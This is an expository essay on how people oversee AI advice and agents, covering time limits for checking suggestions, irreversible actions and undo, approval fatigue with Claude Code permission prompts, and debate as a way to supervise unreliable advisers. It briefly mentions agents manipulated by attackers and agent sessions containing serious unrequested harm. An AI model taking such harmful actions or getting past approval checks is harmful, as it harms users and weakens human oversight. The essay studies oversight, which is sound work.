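Someone with many suggestions to check and a fixed amount of time has to decide which ones to spend it on. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They began with anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it but stop too soon. On one account, stopping early is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and time, so people with more time should adjust further.

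Their first experiment had 47 participants predict whether students would pass or fail a class, based on ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they made 36 predictions while seeing the AI's answer. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to create an error that participants should have been able to catch. Each person completed blocks with 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case, and could not move on to the next case until the time ran out.

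People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated increase was one percentage point per second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the limit, so extra time did not make them disagree more in general. Since people had to stay for the full time, this is evidence about requiring them to take longer, not about whether they would use optional time.

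Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a formula for the odds that a person chooses a given answer:

final odds = (odds from the facts of the case)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

For an unbiased person, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring means β is larger than 1. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of its answer. With even prior odds, an unbiased person should overrule the AI only if the facts favour the other answer by more than 5.7 to 1. For a person with β = 2, that threshold rises to about 32 to 1.

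The experiment can't show that time lowered β, because people with more time may have found stronger evidence in the student's record. Following the AI was also more reasonable than it looks, because participants believed the 85% figure applied, although only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were right.

The researchers then asked how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. They assumed that extra time never lowers accuracy when the AI has low confidence and never raises it when the AI has high confidence. The second assumption is strong, but it could hold if extra time on high-confidence cases mostly leads people to abandon right answers. They proved that, under these assumptions, the best policy is to give every high-confidence case the minimum time and divide the rest among the low-confidence cases.

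Suppose a person has 1,500 seconds to check 100 AI suggestions, half with low confidence and half with high confidence. They can spend 15 seconds on each, or 25 on each low-confidence suggestion and 5 on each of the others. Assume that checking fixes 10% of errors in 5 seconds, 30% in 15 and 50% in 25, and never makes a right answer wrong. Of the 100 suggestions, 22 are wrong.

| Low-confidence errors | High-confidence errors | Fixed with equal time | Fixed with time based on confidence |
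|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

The policy increases corrections by more than half if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors, but if the AI is often confidently wrong, it takes time away from the errors that most need it. It can also make outcomes worse when confident errors are rare but serious, most of all when nobody can repair the damage. In the first row, equal time fixes an average of 0.6 of the two high-confidence errors, while confidence-based time fixes only 0.2. Equal time would be better if each of those errors did more than ten times as much harm as a low-confidence one.

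A second experiment, with 479 people, tested the policy on 40 student cases. The AI received only seven of the ten facts, so that participants had information it lacked.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | about 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
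| Time based on confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The clearest result is that wrong AI predictions made people less accurate. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people given 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time without the AI's prediction and 37.5% of the time with it. Extra time alone did not undo this drop. Participants did better when they could also see that the AI had low confidence, but no group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so the confidence label may account for most of the improvement.

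The policy did not improve overall accuracy. When people could not see the AI's confidence, those under the policy agreed with its high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group, although they had less time to find objections. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people came to think the AI was worse than it was because they got extra time only on its weakest predictions. If so, changing the time limits also changed people's trust in the AI, which the proof does not take into account.

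Even in high-confidence cases, the AI was right only 70% of the time, so these cases accounted for about six of its 16 errors. More time might not have helped people catch many of these errors, because even those with 25 seconds and no AI were right on only 29.8% of them. Spending time checking a confident error is useful only if the person knows something that the AI has missed.

### The value of further thought

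Computer scientists and psychologists call the expected benefit of thinking further the value of computation, which *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) defines as the expected increase in the value of one's actions. The paper notes that the value of thinking now can depend on how much thinking one can do later. A chess player short of time may reasonably ignore a complicated move because they can't work through all its consequences. Similarly, a 30-second check may not be worth starting with 20 seconds left.

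In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied how people spend their thinking time in more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looked best after a very shallow search and the move that looked best after a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves. In one position, taking a pawn with the queen looked best after the shallow search, but the deep search showed that this would let the opponent force checkmate.

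As the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 0.4, players' average time per move increased by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time somewhat more. Players also spent longer when the first move that came to mind was right but they had good reason to doubt it. The extra thinking did not change the best move, but it could still have been sensible, just as checking an AI's suggestion can be worthwhile even if the suggestion turns out to be right.

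Russek and colleagues also measured what the time cost, by calculating how often players in similar positions won with different amounts of time left. If V(T, U) is the chance of winning with T seconds left in a position of quality U, then spending t seconds to improve the position by ΔU is worthwhile if

V(T − t, U + ΔU) ≥ V(T, U)

This replaces the fixed charge of one cent per second with a penalty that depends on the time left. The chance of winning fell faster as time ran out, so using ten seconds reduced it more for a player with forty seconds left than for one with five minutes. Human players responded less to the time remaining than this difference would justify.

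People can think longer about harder moves and still misjudge how long to think. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, compared what players gained from an extra second on a move with what they lost by having one second less for later moves. He matched moves by the same player at the same stage of games with different time limits. For the strongest players, he couldn't detect a difference between the gain and the loss. Weaker players in fast games, and players who were running out of time, thought for too long. In 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, the gain from extra thought was only about half the loss, and Howard roughly estimates that players spent 40% too long on each move. The five-minute result is weaker than the other two and does not survive a strict correction for multiple tests.

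These players had no adviser, and someone with a suggestion on the screen can stop thinking much sooner. But Howard's results suggest that people short of time may keep checking advice long after the check has stopped being worth the time, which is the opposite mistake from accepting it too quickly.

Time spent is also a poor measure of how well someone has checked. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), an earlier version of Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter's *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), found that professional chess players' faster decisions were better on average. In *Complex decisions*, an LMU article about the research, Sunde suggests that players who take longer may find the position harder, while a quick move can reflect strong intuition. The result therefore doesn't mean that thinking makes moves worse. Howard's comparison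 of games with different time limits, which is much less affected by these differences, found that extra time improved the moves. An overseer who takes a long time over a suggestion may likewise be having trouble understanding it, not checking it carefully.

People can also spend time on choices that hardly matter. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that strong players in games of one to ten minutes thought longest when the evaluations of the leading moves differed by about a tenth of a pawn. Such moves are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. An overseer faces the same temptation when an AI's suggestion is about as good as their own idea.

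In a game against an opponent, a player who thinks longer also gives the opponent more time to think. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models games in which both players can think during a turn but only the mover's clock runs. If an attack becomes available before the opponent has found the defence, the mover can do better by playing it before finishing the analysis. Pausing the mover's clock would not solve this problem, because the opponent could use the pause to find the defence.

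## Choices that cannot be undone

A chess player who accepts a bad sacrifice cannot take it back, so extra time to think helps only before the move. In other tasks, "no undo" can mean different things:

- The rules may stop a person from editing an answer. Someone who has submitted "fake" for a hotel review can't change it, but the mistake has no effect on the next review.
- A move may change every later position. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, had 28 people drive a simulated taxi for twelve steps with an AI's advice. A driver who followed a bad suggestion into an empty district had to start the next step from there.
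- A loss may be beyond repair. A company can apologise for emailing a customer's records to a stranger, but it can't make the stranger forget them.

A task can have one of these features without the others. In the Rush Hour puzzles, for example, each move changed the later positions, but players could reset the board.

An undo command may also restore less than people expect. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) studied the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that can do things such as edit files or send messages. They list three conditions for an exact undo: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message is therefore not an exact undo once anyone has read it. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought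 back the original text but erased the changes another writer had made since.

It can be hard to tell in advance how much of an action an undo will reverse. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's proposals, 75 ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible one. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A user with a few seconds to approve an action is unlikely to judge its reversibility more reliably.

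### One free revision

The judge-advisor design lets people freely revise their answer once. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs. Beforehand, they took a quiz that covered whether they could change a prediction after seeing the advice.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure how well people correct errors before they make a final choice, but not how well they recover afterwards. Suppose two doctors accept the same wrong dose from an AI. One rereads the patient's chart a minute later and cancels the prescription, while the other never notices. Both doctors would get the same score, though only the second doctor's patient would receive the wrong dose.

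People who know they can change their first answer have less reason to work hard on it, so they may get it wrong more often than they would if it were final.

### How errors accumulate

When each move affects the next, a single bad suggestion can ruin the whole game. Suppose a game has five critical moves, and at each one the player has a 10% chance of accepting a bad suggestion. The AI might be wrong on a fifth of these moves, for example, and the player might follow half of its wrong suggestions. For n moves with a chance p of an error at each:

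chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five moves has an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the game is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the player can undo moves and catches half of the errors in time, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 5% per move and about 23% per game.

| Critical moves | At least one error, no undo | At least one uncaught error, undo catches half |
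|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

Undo halves the average number of errors in every row, but in long games most players will still make at least one error they don't catch.

The formula assumes that errors at different moves are independent. In practice, some people trust the AI too much throughout. If half the players accept bad suggestions 20% of the time and the other half never do, the average error rate is still 10% per move. But only 34% of five-move games contain an error, because the errors cluster in the same games. An early mistake can also make later decisions harder, which raises the average number of errors but not the chance of making at least one.

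The calculation also assumes that players are equally careful with and without undo. If having undo made them accept bad suggestions 20% of the time instead of 10%, and they still caught half, the chance of an uncaught error would be back at 41%.

How soon people notice an error matters too, because undoing an early move usually means redoing everything that followed. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised AI agents on tasks with many steps. Confirming steps along the way, instead of only at the end, cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Participants could still repair errors they found at the end, but if a step is irreversible, a check at the end comes too late to correct an error in it.

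### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back once the dam is built. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists call quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

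Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let A be the later value of having acted and N the later value of not having acted. Both are uncertain now, but the decision-maker will learn them before the second period. Writing E for the average over everything they might learn:

option value = E[max(N, A)] − max(E[N], E[A])

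The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who waits for the news can change the plan if the news is useful and keep it otherwise. This holds even if the person doesn't dislike risk.

For example, suppose an AI agent recommends deleting an old database. There is a 70% chance that nobody needs it, in which case deleting it saves $100, and a 30% chance that someone does, in which case deleting it costs $150. On average, deleting it now gains 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $150 = $25. But a colleague who knows whether anyone needs the database will be back tomorrow. If the overseer waits and deletes it only if nobody needs it, the average gain is 0.7 × $100 = $70, so the option value of waiting is $70 − $25 = $45.

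Waiting is worthwhile here if a day's delay costs less than $45. Bernanke gives the same rule for investments, that an investor should commit only when deferring the project costs more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. If the colleague's memory is right only 80% of the time, the option value falls to $22. If the colleague knows nothing, it falls to zero, and the overseer should delete the database today. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats the opportunity to learn more as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

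A good way to undo a choice can be nearly as valuable as waiting, without the delay. If the overseer could restore the database for $20 and avoid the rest of the loss, deleting it now would gain 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $20 = $64 on average. Deleting now is better than waiting if the delay costs more than $6.

The argument fits chess less well. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the person does. A chess player learns whether a sacrifice works mainly by thinking about it, which uses up clock time. Sometimes a person can learn only by acting. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI gives good advice may have to follow some of it, preferably where a mistake would do little harm.

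### More care or more delegation

Making a choice final could make people check AI advice more carefully. In the earlier example of a $2 error, a check was worthwhile if it took up to 20 seconds. If people could undo half of the errors at no cost, an unchecked error would cost only $1 on average, and a check would be worthwhile only if it took up to 10 seconds. Removing the option to undo should therefore double the time that people are willing to spend checking.

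But finality could also push people to hand the choice to the AI. Someone who doubts their own judgement may not want to be responsible for a mistake that nobody can fix, and following the AI gives them an excuse. Higher stakes may not prevent this if checking rarely finds the error, as with the hotel reviews.

No published experiment appears to vary only whether people can undo a choice made with AI advice, so neither prediction has been tested directly. Some indirect evidence comes from studies of final choices without AI, of higher stakes, and of different tasks for AI agents.

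The best-known experiments on final choices did not involve advice. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught 64 students to develop photographs, then asked each to keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some students had a few days to swap prints, while for others the choice was final. A few days later, those whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap. Another group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

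Gilbert and Ebert recognised that students with a final choice might have chosen more carefully. In a second study, they therefore had 60 people choose between two art posters and told them only afterwards whether they could exchange the one they had picked. People came to like their chosen poster more when the choice was final, but not when they could exchange it. Because they chose before learning whether the choice was final, care in choosing can't explain the result, but the study also can't show whether finality makes people more careful. It measured how much people liked their choice, which doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. The samples were small, with 29 people reporting their actual feelings about the posters.

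These results suggest that a person who can't reverse a decision to accept an AI's suggestion may come to see it more favorably, and so be slower to notice that it was wrong. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people who can still change an outcome keep looking for its flaws. If that also holds for AI advice, being able to undo a choice would help people find errors as well as fix them. But students who could swap their prints reported thinking about them no more often than students who could not, so any extra scrutiny was not obvious to them.

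Evidence on stakes favours the prediction that people will take more care over final choices. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. In a further study, 853 participants could not choose whether to receive advice. Among those who received it, money made people more likely to override the advice and more accurate. A final choice also raises the stakes of a mistake, so it might have a similar effect. The comparison is loose, because paying people for right answers adds a reward, while making a choice final removes the chance to correct a mistake.

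The closest study of irreversible actions by AI is *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, which the student couldn't unsend. Students trusted the agent least on this task (3.10 out of 5) and wanted most strongly for it to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5). Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students withdrew their trust more because an action was both irreversible and visible to other people than because the stakes were high.

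The design can't separate the effect of irreversibility from other differences between the tasks. Checking which version of an assignment to submit is also classed as irreversible in the study's table, but it didn't produce the same reaction. The agent only gave advice in that task, and the student could check it before submitting anything. In the email task, the agent acted itself, and a professor would see the result. Any of these differences could explain the ratings. The ratings also measure what students wanted, and a person who wants to approve every email may still approve a bad one.

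A direct test would give everyone the same suggestions and time limit, and vary only whether they can undo their choice. Researchers could tell some participants about the undo option before they choose, to see whether it makes them less careful, and tell others only afterwards, as Gilbert and Ebert did with the posters, to see how many errors they can find and correct.

### Two AI advisers and a late result

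People can recover from a mistake only if they know which decision caused it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in a naval game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to use for defense, and another how many to use for attack. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players had 30 seconds to decide while the battle went on. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

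Moves in this game were final in practice. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes after its launch and could not fly again, and the paper describes no way to call one back. Every player faced the same rule, so the study can't show how finality affected their choices.

The best-scoring players sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI tended to recommend sending several as soon as enemies arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same pattern of defence and attacked later in the next game, although the timing of the attack mattered less than the defence. Players who had attacked early changed their timing more often after bad games than after good ones. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser for bad games and changed their attack timing when they should have changed their defence.

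The data don't fully support the conclusion about blame. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played. They also asked players which AI had given bad suggestions, but didn't analyse the answers. Attack and defence used the same five aircraft, so delaying the attack kept more of them available for defence. A player who delayed may have correctly seen that the defence was failing but chosen a poor remedy.

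The design also makes it hard to tell why players changed what they did. Players lost the hard games most often, and any game that followed a hard one was easier, so some changes after a loss may have been responses to the new game. No group had a single adviser or immediate feedback for comparison, so the study doesn't show that either the delay or the second adviser caused the confusion. The feedback was also less delayed than the paper's title suggests, since a running score stayed on the screen, though players couldn't see how much each launch had contributed to it.

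Still, the game shows a problem with assuming that undo will catch half of all errors. A player who sees the score fall in the fifth minute has to work out which earlier launch was the mistake and which AI recommended it. Undo wouldn't help much if the player took back the wrong launch.

### Approving what AI agents do

A person often has to approve an AI agent's action within seconds, which is a practical problem when the action cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, the company's AI model. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the actions and often labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit. Some of the actions may also have been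 simulations.

Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, they can affect many tasks. If they were spread evenly and independently, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that nobody could undo. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and others would have several.

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. But only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical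 information. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. Interrupting the agent also can't undo some actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Requiring people to approve each action doesn't guarantee that they check it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

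The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused only six. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

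The testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they weren't working on their own code and approving the command did no damage. The study therefore can't show how people behave when they believe a mistake would be permanent. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default on several of its plans. The automated check also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

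One response is to require approval only for actions that would be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of AI agents. In 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the rule would have required approval every time. A simpler rule that required approval before any change to data would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, however, the rule would have interrupted the work for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

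Waghmare and Sufi did not test what people would do when asked to approve an action. If people refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about four of the 29 harmful actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests whether better information would help. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, using four interfaces that showed different amounts of detail about the action, the rules and the likely consequences. The experiment did not vary whether reviewers could reverse an approval.

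## Limits on the number of consultations

Someone who has to approve an AI agent's command could first ask the agent what the command does and why it needs to run. The rules of a task can limit this in several ways:

- A cap on questions gives a person a fixed number for a whole batch of decisions, such as ten questions for 20 commands.
- A cap on turns ends each conversation after a set number of exchanges, and the person can't carry unused turns over to the next case.
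- A cap on hints limits how often a person may see part of a solution, such as the next move.
- A cap on decisions limits how many cases a person handles in one session. It leaves the AI's help unrestricted, but it may keep the person more alert.

A cap on consultations can improve oversight if it covers many cases and people save their questions for the hardest ones. They can't do this if each conversation has its own limit, because unused questions don't carry over. A cap can also make oversight worse, because someone who has run out of questions can't ask the follow-up that would have exposed an error.

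Suppose an AI makes ten suggestions, two of them wrong, and each question about a wrong suggestion has a 50% chance of exposing the error. Someone who asks two questions about every suggestion catches 1.5 errors on average. If they can ask only ten questions in total, the number of errors they catch depends on how they divide the questions among the suggestions.

| How the person spends ten questions | Errors caught on average (of 2) |
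|---|---|
| One on each suggestion | 1.0 |
| Two on each of five suggestions picked at random | 0.75 |
| Two on each of five suggestions that include both errors | 1.5 |

A person who can tell which suggestions are risky loses nothing under this cap. Someone without that ability should spread the questions evenly, but even then will catch a third fewer errors than with 20 questions.

A cap can also change how people treat the answers they get. People may follow advice more when it appears only sometimes, as they did in the alien puzzles. Charging for each AI move, as in Rush Hour, also discourages people from asking, but it lets them buy more help when a case warrants it.

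None of the experiments below varies the limit on consultations while holding the rest of the task fixed, but they show how much people consult the AI when they are free to stop and what an extra turn seems to add.

### What a follow-up question is worth

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation with an AI as a series of checks by a person who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on upper bounds, in each round, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10%, whatever happened in earlier rounds, a false claim survives one round at most 40% of the time and three rounds at most 6.4% of the time (0.4³). A cap of one question would therefore give a much weaker guarantee than a cap of three.

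Extra rounds can also do harm. If the person wrongly rejects a true claim in 10% of rounds, they will accept only about 73% of true claims after three rounds. Someone who tends to see faults that aren't there might therefore do better with fewer questions.

The calculation assumes that every round gives the person a new chance to find the error. This is probably not true if they ask an AI three times whether it is sure, or ask three good questions about a subject they don't understand.

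### Arguing about graduate applicants

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that lets people argue with an AI about its reasons. Participants predicted whether a US university would admit a graduate applicant, using ten facts such as grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters. They first rated how much each fact raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The system then showed the AI's ratings next to theirs and pointed out large differences. A simple prediction model supplied the AI's ratings, and GPT-3.5 conducted the conversation. After each exchange, participants could change their rating, keep it or continue the discussion.

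The AI could change its ratings too:

new AI rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × person's rating] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, as scored by the language model. Both range from 0 to 1. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the AI's rating moves halfway towards the person's. A longer conversation therefore gives people more chances to find the AI's errors, but also more chances to persuade it to change a correct rating.

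Of the 153 participants, 48 used this system and 54 worked alone. The other 51 made a first prediction, then saw the AI's prediction and its rating of each fact, with no discussion. Everyone judged four applicants, chosen because they were difficult cases, and the AI was correct about half the time.

| | AI's ratings, no discussion | AI's ratings with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
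| Final answer matched right advice | 71% | 68% |
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 65% | 47% |
| Median weight of advice | 0.538 | 0.085 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. The table supports this, since people matched wrong advice much less often and right advice almost as often. But the median weight of advice was 0.085, so most people barely moved from their first prediction, and many of those who matched the right advice must have agreed with it from the start. People in the discussion group also had to rate all ten facts before seeing anything from the AI, which the other group did not. Some of the benefit may have come from that careful first answer rather than the conversation, and the study can't separate the two effects.

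Discussion also added about 200 seconds per decision and raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, which works out to roughly 45 extra minutes for each additional right answer. Participants in the discussion group received extra pay for longer sessions, so they had less reason than most people to cut the conversation short.

The median conversation lasted only two rounds. A cap of five would probably have affected few conversations, although some may have been long. A cap of two would have shortened at most half of them, and a cap of one at least half. People discussed a median of two facts per applicant, which suggests that they often spent one round on each fact and asked few follow-ups. If so, a cap of one would mainly have stopped them from discussing a second fact.

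People can notice some errors without conversing with the AI. The AI added 11 percentage points to the ratings of applicants from the US and subtracted 4 from those of applicants from Asia. In the discussion group, 15 of the 48 participants noticed the bias, and some asked the AI why country mattered. The ratings were already on the screen, so a cap on turns would have limited participants' chance to object but would not have hidden the bias.

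### Two rounds of counting shapes

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had exactly two rounds with an AI. Fifty people estimated the number of triangles, squares or stars in each of 20 crowded pictures. They saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers, such as 14 to 16. The AI, which had a very noisy copy of the picture, replied with a list of possible counts. People then saw the picture for another half second and revised their range. The AI updated its list, and they gave a final answer.

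Statisticians call such a list a prediction set. The AI assigned a probability to every possible count, and an algorithm listed the counts that passed a cutoff. It used one cutoff for numbers inside the person's range and another for numbers outside it, which let the researchers control two kinds of error separately. The list could leave out a correct count that the person had included, or one that the person had also missed.

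The algorithm received the right count after each picture and adjusted the cutoffs. It made later lists more inclusive after an error and slightly stricter after a picture without one. With a target of 5%, an error moved the cutoffs 19 times as far as a picture without one, so the adjustments balanced out at one error in 20 pictures. The 5% is a share of all pictures, including those where the person's range was wrong. If people's ranges include the right count for half of the pictures, a 5% target allows the AI to leave it out for 10% of that half.

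The AI's lists had a large influence on people's answers. With the 5% target, people whose initial range included the right count abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI made no error of the first kind and 35.3% of the time when it did. In a version with a looser target, people whose initial range missed the right count found it 35.8% of the time when the AI's list included it and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

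No group stopped after one round, so the study can't show how much the second round added. The 6.4% gives a hint, because those people saw the picture again but got no useful number from the AI, and few of them recovered. Most recoveries probably came from the AI's list, then. But their pictures may have been the hardest, and a wrong list may have drawn them further from the answer. A fair test would give a one-round group the same extra half second of viewing.

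Noorani and colleagues did set a cap of six rounds in a separate medical simulation. A language model played the doctor, so the simulation can't show how a person would ration questions.

### Debates with one turn, two turns or more

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The judge doesn't have to think of every follow-up question, because each adviser has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. A limit on turns can prevent those rebuttals.

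In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave each side of a debate one turn. Professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or a wrong answer to questions about them, supporting each argument with short quotes. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help provided, then up to 30 more to submit an answer.

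Judges did best with the story and quotes but no arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. Accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with only the story, 73.3% with the story and quotes, and 71.7% with the story, quotes and arguments. Time pressure probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help, because limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot, and judges with arguments typically finished in 57 seconds.

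Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) thought judges might need to see each side answer the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain when unsure.

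Judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time after one turn and 72.2% after two. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time after both. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, accuracy rose between the two judgments by 4.1 points with arguments and 3.4 points without them. Almost all of that rise therefore came from something other than the rebuttals, such as a second chance to think. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant when abstentions were set aside. This is the most direct evidence on an extra turn, because the same judges answered the same questions before and after it.

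Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges decide when to stop. Judges could question the debaters, and had to state the probability of each answer after every round. Their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. The charge was small, since raising p from 80% to 83% paid for another round. It also cost judges no money, because they earned an hourly wage and the score only determined their place on a leaderboard.

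Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 "consultancies" (p = 0.04), in which they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. These experiments differed from the earlier ones in many ways besides the number of turns.

| | One turn | Two turns | Judge decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | drawn from 19 university debaters and researchers |
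| Limit | 90 seconds, plus 30 to submit | 5 minutes per judgment | small charge per extra round |
| Could judges read the story? | yes, briefly | yes, briefly | no, only the debaters' quotes |
| Could judges ask questions? | no | no | yes |
| Comparison | quotes without arguments | quotes without arguments | a single adviser |
| Accuracy with debate | 71.7% (on about half of the questions) | 72.2% | 84% |
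| Accuracy in the comparison | 73.3% (on the same questions) | 74.8% | 74% |

The most important difference between the experiments is what debate was compared with. Parrish's judges could look for the answer in the story, so the arguments had to help them more than the story alone did. Michael's judges knew almost nothing without the debaters and usually began within five percentage points of 50%. That could explain why debate beat a single, often dishonest adviser in Michael's experiment but did not beat direct access to the evidence in Parrish's experiments, even if extra turns had no effect.

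Michael and colleagues give some evidence that judges stopped too early. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped right after switching sides, before anyone could respond. There were about 25 wrong decisions in total, so these two groups make up around eight debates. If one more round had corrected all of them, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. But the percentages cover only wrong decisions, so they don't show that judges who stopped early were wrong more often than the rest. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in these situations, which would set a minimum amount of consultation instead of a cap.

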